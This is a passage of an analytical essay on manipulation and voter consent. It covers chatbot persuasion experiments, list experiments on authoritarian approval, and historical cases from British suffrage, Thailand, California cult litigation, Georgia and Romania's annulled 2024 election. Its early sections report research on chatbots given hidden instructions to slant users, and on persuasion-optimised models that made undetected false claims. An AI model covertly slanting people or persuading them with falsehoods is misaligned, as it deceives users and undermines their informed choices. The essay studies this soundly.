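The hidden version had few chances to persuade, because it raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of its users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everybody, but 40% still never encountered it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about rent is probably a weak form of persuasion. The weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

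Some users noticed something was wrong. They rated the hidden version as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it about as much as the others did. A company that slanted its chatbot more heavily would risk being found out, and Velez and colleagues point out that auditors can check for slant by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions.

A determined company might sway people more, because the researchers kept their instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, so participants should have been easier to sway than voters in a heated election.

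The emergency-powers case falls between the two versions. Citizens raised the subject themselves because a referendum was coming, but they thought they were getting information rather than an argument. In a similar part of the experiment, before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which for some of them had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation about basic income. When people bring up a topic themselves, a hidden slant may therefore have about half the effect of open argument, though this is only a rough guide because the topics were different.

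### Persuaded by facts, some of them false

Suppose a voter who opposes the extension asks the assistant about it and gets 22 factual claims in reply, six or seven of them false. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated roughly these numbers in 2025 for a chatbot that combined the most persuasive methods they had tested. The voter now supports the extension. Did the assistant manipulate her, or did it persuade her with evidence, some of which was wrong?

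The false claims do not seem to have been especially persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, however, false claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones did, and participants could hardly tell the two apart. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). So part of the voter's new opinion probably rests on false claims that she can't identify.

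That makes her misinformed, but not necessarily manipulated. A neighbour who repeats a wrong statistic in good faith misleads her without manipulating her. With the assistant, it matters how its makers chose its answers. In some of the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A government that chose its assistant's answers this way would be choosing them for their effect, whether or not they were true, and once it knew that this reduced accuracy, it could not claim that the errors were honest mistakes.

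The number of claims raises a separate difficulty. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The voter is responding to reasons in the first two cases, but in the third she is responding to length, which a chatbot can produce for any side of any question. We cannot tell from the experiments which explanation is right. How the effects faded is weak evidence against the third, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

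We could test whether manipulation produced this voter's approval by telling her which claims were false and how the designers chose the answers. If she still supports the extension, she has endorsed her new view on reflection, and the critic has no grounds for discounting it. A researcher could do the same with a random sample of users and count how many change their minds.

Until someone does that, the figures from persuasion experiments measure *influence*. The 21 points include changes of mind by people who heard a good argument for the first time and were right to be moved by it, so a critic who treats all 21 as manipulation is assuming what she needs to show.

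### Whether people mean the approval they express

Some people who seem to have been manipulated into approval may only be pretending to approve. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification and used it to explain why the communist governments of eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell in 1989. Mercier takes a similar view of dictatorships in the strategy+business article *The evolution of trust*. He thinks that even Nazi and Stalinist propaganda changed surprisingly few minds, and that North Koreans go along with their government's propaganda to stay safe.

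Researchers can use a list experiment to check whether people misreport their support for a president. They show half of their respondents, chosen at random, the names of three politicians and ask how many they support, without asking which. The other half see the same three names plus the president's. If the first group supports 1.1 politicians on average and the second 1.9, the difference of 0.8 means about 80% support the president. In the second group, a respondent's answer reveals their opinion of him only if they support none of the four or all of them.

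Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter tried this in Russia in early 2015, a year after the annexation of Crimea. In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), they estimated from the lists that about 80% of respondents supported Vladimir Putin, within ten points of the share who said so when asked directly. They concluded that most of his popularity was real.

In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), they repeated the exercise with surveys from late 2020 to mid-2022, and the lists gave figures 10 to 20 points below the direct answers. Some of this gap, and perhaps most of it, came from the method rather than from growing fear, because people seem to undercount when a list gets longer. Lists with names that nobody had reason to lie about also gave low figures. In *Solid support or secret dissent?* (2022), Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub used a list to measure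 support for the invasion of Ukraine soon after it began. Support was about ten points lower than in direct answers, but still a majority.

The gap in China is larger. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did so in list experiments. They regard this as an upper limit because some people may not trust the list to protect them. But if Chinese respondents also undercount on longer lists, the true figure could be higher. The estimates show that direct polls in China exaggerate support, but not precisely by how much.

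These results make it hard to argue that approval of such governments is mostly pretence, but they do not show that the approval should count. A Russian may sincerely approve of Putin because state television has hidden his failures from her, and a list experiment will record her as a genuine supporter. A critic should also avoid counting the same people twice. If ten of the 80 points in a ruler's approval rating come from frightened people who privately oppose him, those people cannot also be counted as won over by his propaganda.

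In the invented referendum the secret ballot matched the polls, so the critics still have to show that the assistant changed enough votes.

### The arithmetic of the 55%

Suppose that 30% of the voters asked the assistant about the extension, and that its slant raised approval among them by 9 percentage points compared with balanced answers. The effect on the whole vote is 30% of 9, or 2.7 points. Without the slant, 52.3% would have approved, which is still a majority.

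Both figures are invented but plausible. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude during one week in September 2026 concerned elections or voting. At that rate, users who have ten conversations a week for eight weeks would average 0.4 such conversations, so at most two in five would have any. If a hidden slant on a topic the user has raised works about half as well as open argument, it might move approval by around ten points.

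The majority depends on the slant only if the slant accounts for at least 5 points. If 30% of voters encountered it, it must have shifted their support by about 17 points. If it shifted their support by 9 points, it must have reached 56% of all voters. A critic can therefore specify in advance what she would need to find, and the company's records could show how many people asked about the extension and what answers they got.

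The experiment on hidden persuasion does little to support the critics. Its 1-point effect is already an average over everyone who used the slanted chatbot, including those who never encountered the subject. Even if every voter had used such an assistant, 54% would have approved without it, or 51.3% if the effect were at the top of its margin of error. Open conversations, at 21 points each, could have produced the majority if 24% of voters had had one. But Velez and colleagues measured that effect minutes after the conversation, and only in people whose existing view the chatbot argued against. An assistant arguing for the extension can gain votes only from opponents, so it would have to reach nearly half of them shortly before they voted. They may also be harder to persuade, since the open conversation moved opponents of basic income only about half as far as it moved supporters.

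Whether manipulation decided a vote depends as much on the margin as on the method. If the extension had passed with 50.5%, an effect of half a point could have decided it, and no experiment of ordinary size could show whether it had. Courts face the same difficulty when they consider annulling an election over online influence, as Romania's did in 2024.

### What such sums leave out

The calculation assumes the assistant had no effect on the 70% who never asked it. But some of them have friends who did ask and passed on what they learned, which would make the real effect larger than 2.7 points.

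It also covers a single eight-week campaign, so it is weak evidence about the effects of eight years of hidden persuasion. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans of different ages. Half a century after the Nazi regime fell, the share of committed anti-Semites among those who had grown up under it was two to three times as high as in the population as a whole. This counts against Mercier's claim that such propaganda achieved little, although the indoctrination worked best in districts where anti-Semitic parties had been popular before 1914, which supports him.

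The most serious gap in the evidence concerns governments that control every major source of information. A persuasion experiment compares people who hear a slanted message with people who do not, but both groups still have the same newspapers, teachers and neighbours. If all of those carry the same message, the experiment can measure only the effect of one more repetition, which may be close to zero because the other sources have already persuaded people. The near-zero effects of American campaign visits are therefore not evidence about the effect of manipulation in such a country.

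Some researchers have instead studied what happens when one independent news source reaches voters. During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, only some places could receive NTV, the one national television channel independent of the government. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) estimated in *Media and Political Persuasion* that access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 points. That is far more than any leaflet achieves, and it would have been enough to reverse the result of the invented referendum.

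For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone changed little, because few students looked for politically sensitive news. But when the researchers encouraged some of them to read foreign news, those students kept reading it after the encouragement stopped. They learned more, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. Before the encouragement, most of them would probably have told a pollster sincerely that they were content with the news they had.

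How much weight to give the 2.7 points depends on what else voters could read and watch. If the opposition had its own newspapers and broadcasters and could answer the assistant in public, 2.7 points is a fair estimate, and a critic who thinks the true figure is twice as large should say which votes she has in mind. If the government had closed those outlets years earlier, the estimate leaves out most of what she objects to. Ministers could not then cite the assistant's small effect as proof that voters had made up their own minds, but the critic could not measure the larger effect until the outlets had reopened and people had spent time using them.

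## What happened when votes and beliefs were declared not people's own

People who have acted on a charge of manipulation have rarely waited for estimates of its effect. Lawmakers in Britain, protesters in Thailand, parents in California and the government of Georgia all concluded that other people's votes or beliefs were not their own, but they acted on that conclusion in very different ways.

### Poor voters in Britain

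In eighteenth-century England, a man could vote for his county's members of parliament only if he held freehold land worth at least forty shillings (£2) a year. Blackstone (1765), in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, explained that such rules excluded people so poor that others thought they had "no will of their own". He argued that poor men would be tempted to sell their votes or give in to pressure, which would let someone rich or cunning control many votes. In his view, excluding the poor therefore made the remaining voters more equal.

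Blackstone wrote that if everyone could be expected to vote freely, then everyone, "however poor", should have a vote, because parliament decides what happens to their property, liberty and lives. His argument for excluding poor people therefore depends on the factual claim that they were too dependent on others to vote freely, and he offered little evidence for it. He also claimed that hardly any free agent lacked a vote somewhere in the kingdom, but a survey in 1780 counted about 214,000 voters in England and Wales, roughly one adult man in ten.

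Blackstone's own figures show that the forty-shilling rule was a poor test of independence. Parliament had chosen that sum in the fifteenth century, when it could support a man for a year. Blackstone estimated that the same living cost £20 in his day, so a man could qualify with a tenth of the income he needed to be independent. A prosperous farmer on a long lease had no county vote, because his land was not freehold.

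But many voters really were dependent. They had to declare their choice in public, and The Gazette's *The Ballot Act 1872* describes how men who voted against a landlord or employer risked losing their home or job. An account quoted in Irish Legal News' *Irish Legal Heritage* describes Irish tenants being marched to the polling place, locked up until polling day and made to vote in front of the landlord or his agent.

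The historian and MP George Grote went further than Blackstone. According to History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot*, he thought virtually every elector, rich or poor, treated his vote as something to buy or sell. But Grote wanted to make electors' votes secret rather than take away their right to vote. In 1851 Richard Cobden, another radical politician, said he wanted the ballot to protect everybody "from the influence of everybody else". John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot because he thought a voter holds his vote in trust for the public and should have to answer for how he uses it. Parliament adopted the secret ballot in 1872, five years after giving many urban working men the vote.

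The secret ballot had mixed results. At the next general election, in 1874, many Irish voters defied their landlords, and supporters of home rule won about 60 of Ireland's 103 seats. But home rulers had already won some by-elections under open voting, so the ballot does not fully explain their success. PoliticsHome quotes commissioners who reported in 1880 that the ballot had done nothing to check bribery, since voters could now take money from both sides. Their one hope was that bribers could no longer tell whether they were wasting their money. Secrecy did not calm every election either. History of Parliament's *The Secret Ballot* (2022) found no newspaper reports of violence at ten general elections in Pontefract before the reform, but did find some afterwards.

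Blackstone was right that many poor men could not vote freely. But a tenant who votes for his landlord's candidate when watched, and against him when alone, has a will of his own. His public vote is preference falsification, which a secret ballot can prevent. The secret ballot could not change the mind of a tenant who sincerely thought his landlord knew best, but it did not take away his vote.

### Rural voters in Thailand

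Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire, became prime minister of Thailand in 2001 after promising cheap health care and loans for villages. In 2005 his party won 377 of the 500 seats in parliament, with its strongest support in the north and the poorer north-east. His opponents, many of them middle-class people in Bangkok, accused him of corruption, of bullying the press and of waging a "war on drugs" in which more than 2,000 people died. They also said he won his majorities because villagers sold their votes or did not understand politics. A stock Thai phrase describes such villagers as "stupid, poor and sick".

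The army overthrew Thaksin in September 2006, but his allies won the next election. In 2008 the People's Alliance for Democracy, the "yellow shirts" who had led the protests against him, proposed a parliament with 70% of its members appointed and 30% elected. Thaksin's sister Yingluck won the 2011 election. A new protest movement then disrupted the February 2014 election and demanded that an unelected "people's council" reform the country before anyone voted again. The army took power that May. Many supporters of the two movements welcomed the coups.

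Vote buying was real. In a national survey by the economist Pasuk Phongpaichit and colleagues, 30% of household heads said someone had offered them money at the 1996 general election. Thais call the eve of an election "the night of the howling dogs", because canvassers going from house to house with cash set the dogs barking. Before the February 2026 election, Bangkok Post's *ABOUT Politics* (2026) reported a new survey suggesting vote buying was still widespread, and Prachatai's *vote buying* blamed weak enforcement.

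But an offer of money does not show that the money decided the vote. Rival candidates often paid the same people, who then voted in secret. The anthropologist Andrew Walker, who did fieldwork in a northern Thai village in the Thaksin years, found that villagers compared candidates by whether they were local, generous and able to get things done. A candidate who gave nothing might look mean, but a gift did not settle the choice.

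Bangkok Post's *Vote buying claims nothing but dangerous nonsense* gives another reason villagers took elections seriously. New local elections had them voting several times a year, often for people they knew, and they could see what came of it. Thaksin then showed them that a vote could matter nationally too. A woman at a protest in 2010 told researchers that people in Bangkok already lived well and did not need elections to change things, but people like her did. Even so, according to the article, vote buying has not disappeared.

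Rural voters also had good reasons to support Thaksin, even without being paid for their votes. The economists Jonathan Gruber, Nathaniel Hendren and Robert Townsend studied his health scheme, which let people see a doctor for 30 baht, less than a dollar. Before the scheme began, more babies died in poorer provinces than in richer ones. Afterwards, that difference disappeared.

The results of later elections are even harder to explain by money. Thaksin's allies won in 2007 under rules written by his opponents, although they still had plenty of money. In 2023 Move Forward, a young party with few of the local canvassers who hand out cash, won the most seats, including 32 of the 33 in Bangkok. Senators appointed by the military then helped to stop its leader from becoming prime minister. Supporters of appointed politicians had pointed to the ignorance of villagers, but these senators were also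 overriding voters in the capital.

The senators got this power from a constitution that 61% of voters had approved in a 2016 referendum. The military government had arrested people who campaigned against the draft and threatened critics with up to ten years in prison. Anyone who discounts Thaksin's majorities because of money and influence has at least as much reason to discount the referendum result.

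Shortly before the 2026 election, The Straits Times' *‘Money being thrown around to buy votes’* found northern and north-eastern voters sceptical of handouts. One woman said she shut the door on anyone who tried to buy her vote, and a farmer preferred help with jobs and markets. A few interviews prove little about millions of voters. But the surveys and fieldwork support the limited conclusion that many candidates paid for votes and that these payments do not explain why Thaksin kept winning.

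### Converts in California

In the 1970s some young Americans left college or gave up careers to join new religions, and spent long days selling flowers on the street for them. Some parents could not believe that their children had chosen this life. They hired "deprogrammers", who seized converts and argued with them, often behind a locked door, until they gave up the faith. Abducting an adult is a crime, so other parents looked for a legal way to do the same.

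In 1977, the parents of five members of the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, asked a San Francisco court for custody of their adult children. The law allowed a court to appoint a conservator for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". The parents' psychiatrist, who had interviewed the converts for little more than an hour, reported wide eyes, childlike smiles and a limited set of answers. He blamed "coercive persuasion", a professional term for brainwashing, which researchers had studied in prisoners of the Korean War. A psychologist said that the converts' drawings resembled those of such prisoners.

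Experts opposing the parents' bid for custody tested the converts and found nothing wrong. They called the idea that coercive persuasion could work without captivity, drugs or hypnosis speculative. One of the five converts had left the group and returned after four days of reflection. The trial judge still gave the parents temporary custody, explaining that he could see a parent's love for a child and did not have to go beyond that.

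In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), the California Court of Appeal set aside the orders for the two converts who still objected. The judges thought a court could tell when someone had been tricked out of property, but that the same legal wording was too vague to apply to ideas, because advertising and television expose everyone to artful people. A court would also have to judge the faith itself to decide whether faith or coercion had produced a conversion. The state could force treatment on an adult only if she was gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide her own food, clothing or shelter. Allowing more would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

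The other three converts had recanted within three weeks of the original orders, while in their parents' custody. Their parents could see this as proof that they had been right, but the converts' former lawyers could not tell whether the first to recant had acted freely. On Williams's principle, a change of mind that custody produced cannot justify the custody. What the three said later, when nobody was holding them, is better evidence. In 1979 one of them, Barbara Underwood, and her mother published a critical memoir of Barbara's time in the church.

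The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the idea that the church's methods were irresistible by following more than 1,000 people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90 percent did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Her critics replied that it was remarkable for a short workshop to win any full-time members, and that the church's Californian recruiters were more systematic and deceptive than its British ones. These points are fair, but they support a much weaker claim than the one deprogrammers made to parents. Barker also reports that converts who escaped deprogramming often returned to the movement more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents.

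David Molko's experience shows how deceptive the Californian recruiters could be. In January 1979 two strangers at a San Francisco bus stop invited Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, to dinner and denied any religious connection. He spent the next twelve days in lectures and group activities, mostly at a rural camp, before anyone told him the group belonged to the Unification Church. He stayed, joined the church and gave it $6,000. Deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him as he left his bar examination, and three days later he gave up the church. He and another former member, Tracy Leal, then sued it for fraud.

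Members of the Unification Church recruited David Molko and Tracy Leal without revealing who ran the group, but both knew by the time they formally joined. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California had to consider whether learning the truth had cured the deception. The majority held that it had not if indoctrination had already left them unable to judge for themselves, and that a jury should decide whether they had lost that ability. Justice Carl Anderson dissented, arguing that they had kept thinking throughout. Molko had complained about the lectures, threatened to hit a member who followed him around, and still doubted that Moon was the Messiah. Anderson argued that a convert who learns of a deception and still affirms the belief makes it his own.

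Anderson was describing reflective endorsement, and the majority's answer shows a weakness in that test. If an influence has damaged someone's ability to reflect, her continued acceptance is weak evidence that her beliefs are her own. But anyone who wants to ignore that acceptance can claim such damage, so the claim needs separate evidence. The same claim could be made about Molko and Leal's later views, because they came to see their conversion as brainwashing only after other people had abducted them and argued them out of their new beliefs.

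Psychologists could not agree on that evidence. Margaret Singer, an expert for Molko and Leal, led an American Psychological Association (APA) task force on deceptive persuasion. In *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, Singer and her colleagues (1986) claimed that a significant percentage of cult members suffered harm. The APA's board on social and ethical responsibility rejected the draft in a memo, saying it lacked scientific rigour (APA, 1987). One outside reviewer wrote that "brainwashing" explained nothing, and another that the field had no good, hard data. But the board also said it had too little information to take a position. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* complains that scholars later presented the memo as the profession's final verdict. The APA had also joined a brief in Molko's case, then narrowly voted to withdraw while the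 task force's report was pending (APA, 1989).

The California judges also left the scientific dispute unsettled. They allowed the lawsuit because a fraud claim by former members would not force anyone to leave a church or give up a belief. They rejected a proposal to let relatives deprogram people against their will. The Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules* reported that in 1989 an appeal court rejected a brainwashing claim against the Hare Krishna movement because nobody had physically restrained the young woman. There was strong evidence that recruitment was deceptive, but not that converts had lost the power to choose.

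### Protesters in Georgia

Governments also accuse street protesters of being manipulated. In spring 2024 Georgian Dream, Georgia's ruling party since 2012, proposed a law requiring any civic group or news outlet that received more than 20% of its income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Tens of thousands of people marched against it. The party's founder, the billionaire Bidzina Ivanishvili, told a rally that a "global war party" was using foreign-funded groups to gain power and drag Georgia into war with Russia. Parliament passed the law in May over the president's veto.

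Georgian Dream claimed victory in a disputed election that October. On 28 November, Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze announced that Georgia would put off talks on joining the European Union until the end of 2028. Crowds gathered outside parliament every night. Police detained more than 400 people in the first weeks, and the country's ombudsman reported that officers had beaten many of them. In 2025 parliament required government approval for foreign grants. That August, prosecutors had a court freeze the accounts of seven leading civic groups, which they accused of buying gas masks and other equipment for protesters.

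Many Georgian civic groups lived largely on American and European grants, and citizens can reasonably want to know who funds the organisations that try to persuade them. But a grant that buys someone a gas mask does not show that the donor also supplied her opinions. For years, polls had found that about four in five Georgians wanted to join the European Union. The constitution requires the state to pursue membership, and Georgian Dream itself had promised it in the October campaign, so foreign influence is not needed to explain why people wanted it.

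In early 2025 the United States cut off most of its foreign aid, including grants that Georgian Dream had blamed for unrest, but Georgians kept protesting nightly for the rest of the year. This makes it hard to believe that American money kept people in the streets. It does not show how much the organisers depended on grants, because the crowds shrank and European money kept coming.

The government's opponents made a similar charge. President Salome Zourabichvili called the October election a "Russian special operation". International observers had reported pressure on voters, especially public employees, which was good reason to investigate the result. But the president's phrase could also be used to dismiss every Georgian Dream voter as a tool of Moscow, much as Ivanishvili dismissed the marchers as tools of the West.

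### Changing the conditions or removing the chooser

Blackstone and the reformers of 1872 both worried that powerful men controlled poor men's votes. The reformers made voting secret, whereas Blackstone defended a rule that denied poor men the vote. If the reformers had been wrong about landlords, tenants would have kept voting as before, but a poor man whom Blackstone misjudged had no vote with which to show it. The Thai proposal for a mostly appointed parliament had the same defect, since it would have reduced villagers' power to prove their critics wrong at the next election.

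Molko's lawsuit also changed the conditions under which people chose to join, by making it costly for recruiters to lie about who they were, but it left current members free to stay. The parents in San Francisco, by contrast, wanted to put someone else in charge of the converts, so that the converts' objections would no longer count.

One objection is that changing the conditions helps too few people. A convert who has lost the ability to judge will not sue, and she may refuse voluntary help, such as the ideologically neutral counselling that the psychologist Dick Anthony proposed for members of new religions. Some people will therefore stay in groups that they would leave if they could think more clearly. The Court of Appeal accepted this except in cases of grave disability, where the law already had procedures to protect the patient. That seems right when the evidence is weak, such as a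 childlike smile.

Some remedies are hard to place on either side. A law that only required Georgian groups to publish their donors would have given citizens more information to judge by. The actual law labelled the groups as serving a foreign power, and some could barely work after their accounts were later frozen. Annulling an election takes away a choice voters have already made, but they can choose again if a fair vote follows soon. Luxemburg wanted such a vote after the Constituent Assembly was dissolved, and Romania's court ordered one in 2024.

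Four cases are too few to show how often people abuse the charge of manipulation, and these four were chosen because they caused bitter and well-documented disputes. When a judge finds that a candidate bribed voters in one constituency and orders a new poll there, few people outside it hear about the case. A collection of famous cases may therefore make the charge look more dangerous than it usually is.

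## Romania's annulled election of 2024

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few had expected to do well, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, the leader of a small liberal party, came second with 19.2%, only 2,740 votes ahead of the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. The Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before Georgescu and Lasconi were due to meet in a run-off.

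Unlike Lenin's government, the judges did not claim a right to rule, and they ordered a new vote. But they also cancelled about nine million ballots because of how one candidate had won his votes, and he could not run in the new election.

### Two rulings in one week

The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, describes the sequence of events in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). On 27 November two candidates asked the court to annul the first round, alleging that others had broken campaign finance rules and deceived voters. The judges ordered a recount of every ballot and confirmed the result on 2 December.

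On 4 December the authorities declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The services argued that the reach and coordination of Georgescu's online promotion suggested a "state actor", according to *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024) by the Polish research institute OSW. They pointed to Russia without naming it. According to the files, the Romanian IT businessman Bogdan Peșchir spent around €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok. The Brussels Times' *ECHR rejects appeal against Romanian presidential election annulment* puts payments to TikTok users in the month before the vote at $381,000. The Polish institute PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election* reports about 85,000 cyberattacks on the electoral infrastructure on election day. None succeeded, so the dispute is about the campaign rather than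 the vote count.

On 6 December the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled "the entire electoral process" and ordered the authorities to restart it from the beginning. The deadline for complaints about the first round had passed, and the judges acted on their own initiative. They relied on a constitutional clause that makes the court responsible for ensuring that presidential elections follow proper procedure.

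### What the judges objected to

The fullest English summary of the judges' reasons is in the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*. Georgescu had told the electoral authority that he spent nothing on his campaign, but the declassified notes contradicted him. Videos promoting him lacked the marks that Romanian law requires on electoral advertising, so viewers could not tell they were watching advertisements. The judges also thought his opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence had disadvantaged the other candidates.

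These complaints all concern a campaign's conduct, but the judges also made a claim about its effect. They held that voters have a right to protection from "unjustified impact" on their voting behaviour through unlawful and disproportionate acts, and that the promotion of Georgescu had led to misinformation and manipulation of the vote. They did not estimate how many votes the promotion had changed.

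Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared it inadmissible. The court found that the convention's right to free elections covers the choice of a legislature, and that Romania's president is not part of one. In its *Q&A* (2025), the court explained that it had judged neither the fairness of the election nor the annulment. Neither side can therefore cite the decision on the merits.

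### How high the bar should be

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court may invalidate an election. The Commission answered in general terms and did not rule on Romania's annulment. It said that voters must normally be able to trust that their vote is final, so annulment is a last resort. A court needs clearly established facts proving significant irregularities that may have influenced the outcome.

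Some press accounts describe a stricter test. The Green European Journal reports that the commission allows annulment only when a court can show that irregularities directly affected the result. The January report rejects that requirement as "too high a hurdle" and instead requires "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. The commission endorsed the report in March, and the final version, available in French as *Rapport urgent sur l'annulation des résultats des élections par les cours constitutionnelles* (2025), has the same standard. The difference matters if officials lose a box of 5,000 ballots in a race won by 3,000 votes, because the missing ballots might have changed the winner but nobody can prove that they would have.

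Individual countries can demand more than the European standard, and Romania seems to. The Venice Commission lists it with Norway as a state where the judge must apparently find it more likely than not that the irregularities affected the result. Romania also has a statute with detailed rules for annulling a presidential election when a competitor applies, and the commission notes that the judges did not mention this statute. The annulment may therefore have met the European standard but not the Romanian one.

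When someone challenges an election, they normally have to supply the evidence. A court that acts on its own initiative has a heavier burden, because the judges themselves must show what evidence they relied on and why it convinced them that irregularities may have affected the outcome. The commission rightly justifies this burden by pointing out that courts normally cannot choose their cases, so a court that can pick out an election and annul it has an "enormous power", which should have a clear legal basis. The court must also let the affected candidates submit evidence and arguments, and its reasons must be open to scrutiny. Classified intelligence may provide context for the decision but cannot be its only basis, because outsiders cannot check it.

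The commission was most sceptical about annulling an election because of what candidates had said. Candidates campaign to convince people, and their opponents often regard what they say as disinformation. Because European law protects political speech, the commission found it "currently hard to see" how the form or content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment. It treated money and transparency separately, since a judge can decide whether a candidate broke the funding rules without deciding whether anything the candidate said was true. Success on social media does not show that a candidate broke any rule. But the commission did not think foreign interference any less serious than domestic breaches, and it accepted that a court may consider the protection of a state's sovereignty.

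### The case for annulment

Defenders of the annulment can first point to campaign spending. Candidates have to declare what they spend so that voters and rivals can see who is backing them. If the files were right, somebody spent hundreds of thousands of euros promoting a man who declared nothing. A candidate who risks only a fine for this can treat it as another campaign expense. The Venice Commission agrees, saying that campaign rules would lose their effect if judges could not annul an election even for extreme violations.

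The result was also close enough for the promotion to have mattered. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu in third place. If one in six of Georgescu's voters would have stayed at home without the hidden promotion, he would have missed the run-off. Only 2,740 votes separated Lasconi, in second place, from Ciolacu, so the promotion could have decided who faced Georgescu by drawing slightly more votes from one of them than from the other. The judges did not make this argument, which is probably the best one for saying that the irregularities "may have" affected the outcome.

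One in six is a lot, given how little leaflets and canvassers achieve in American general elections. But paid visibility probably counts for much more in a race like Georgescu's. He was a little-known independent among more than a dozen candidates, with no party label to help him, and people don't vote for someone they have never heard of.

The judges also had very little time, because Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off when the court ruled. Delaying an election is disruptive, but removing a president who has taken office would be much worse. In Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart*, Ciolacu calls the annulment "the only correct solution". He had an obvious interest in a new election because he had narrowly missed the run-off. Lasconi condemned the ruling, which took away her place in the run-off.

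### The case against annulment

The run-off on 8 December would have tested whether voters still wanted Georgescu once they knew how he had become popular, which is close to a test of reflective endorsement for a whole electorate. The files came out on 4 December, and the press covered little else. If Georgescu had then won a majority, it would have been hard to argue that hidden advertising had deceived those voters. The test would have been imperfect, because four days is a short time, the accounts promoting Georgescu could have carried on, and people whose candidate had narrowly missed the run-off could not have voted for that candidate. But the judges needed to explain why they preferred to cancel the election, and according to the Green European Journal, they never explained why this was a proportionate response.

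Stefan Hofmann, who heads the Romanian office of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, told the journal that the authorities could have considered disqualifying Georgescu and holding the run-off anyway. That would have preserved most votes but discarded the 2.1 million cast for him. The authorities would also have had to decide whether Lasconi should win unopposed or face Ciolacu, who had finished third.

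The procedure was also weak. The judges reversed their own decision after four days without first hearing either finalist, and they relied on summaries by agencies whose sources outsiders could not check. *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), published the day after the ruling on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning". The Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH argues in *Venice Commission* that the annulment violated several of that commission's standards. The group seems right, at least about the requirement of a hearing.

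The judges also let the result of the parliamentary election stand, which was held on 1 December, a week after the presidential vote. Hodea (2026) reports in *Nicușor Dan* that President Nicușor Dan explained in November 2026 that nothing exceptional had happened in the parliamentary election. By contrast, Georgescu had been at about 3% in the polls two weeks before he won almost 23%. A jump like that is some evidence that an unusual campaign had worked. But a court that reacts to surprising results will mostly annul the victories of outsiders, because a win by an established party is not surprising, even if that party broke the same rules.

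### Russian influence and undeclared money

Prosecutors later produced much more evidence of a foreign operation. According to the Green European Journal, the prosecutors' report of September 2025 names four companies, AdNow, MGID, Geozo and AdsKeeper, as builders of a Russian-linked network that included more than 2,000 Facebook pages, clickbait advertising and copies of trusted news sites. Its operators first looked for people who responded to anti-government material. Nearer the vote, they reportedly used the same pages and channels to support Georgescu. But neither the prosecutors nor the judges showed how the operation had changed voting, or whether Georgescu's success depended on it.

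Voters also had their own reasons for supporting Georgescu. Hofmann thinks many felt "isolated and shut out from opportunity", and that Georgescu offered them recognition. Lasconi had also run against the political establishment, and nobody accuses Russia of promoting her. Together, she and Georgescu won 42% of the vote.

Some of the money may have come from Romanians rather than from Moscow. Peșchir is Romanian. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax inspectors had traced one of the suspicious TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which had its own presidential candidate. The party had paid for videos in which influencers described an ideal president without naming one, and commenters named Georgescu. The party denied intending to help him.

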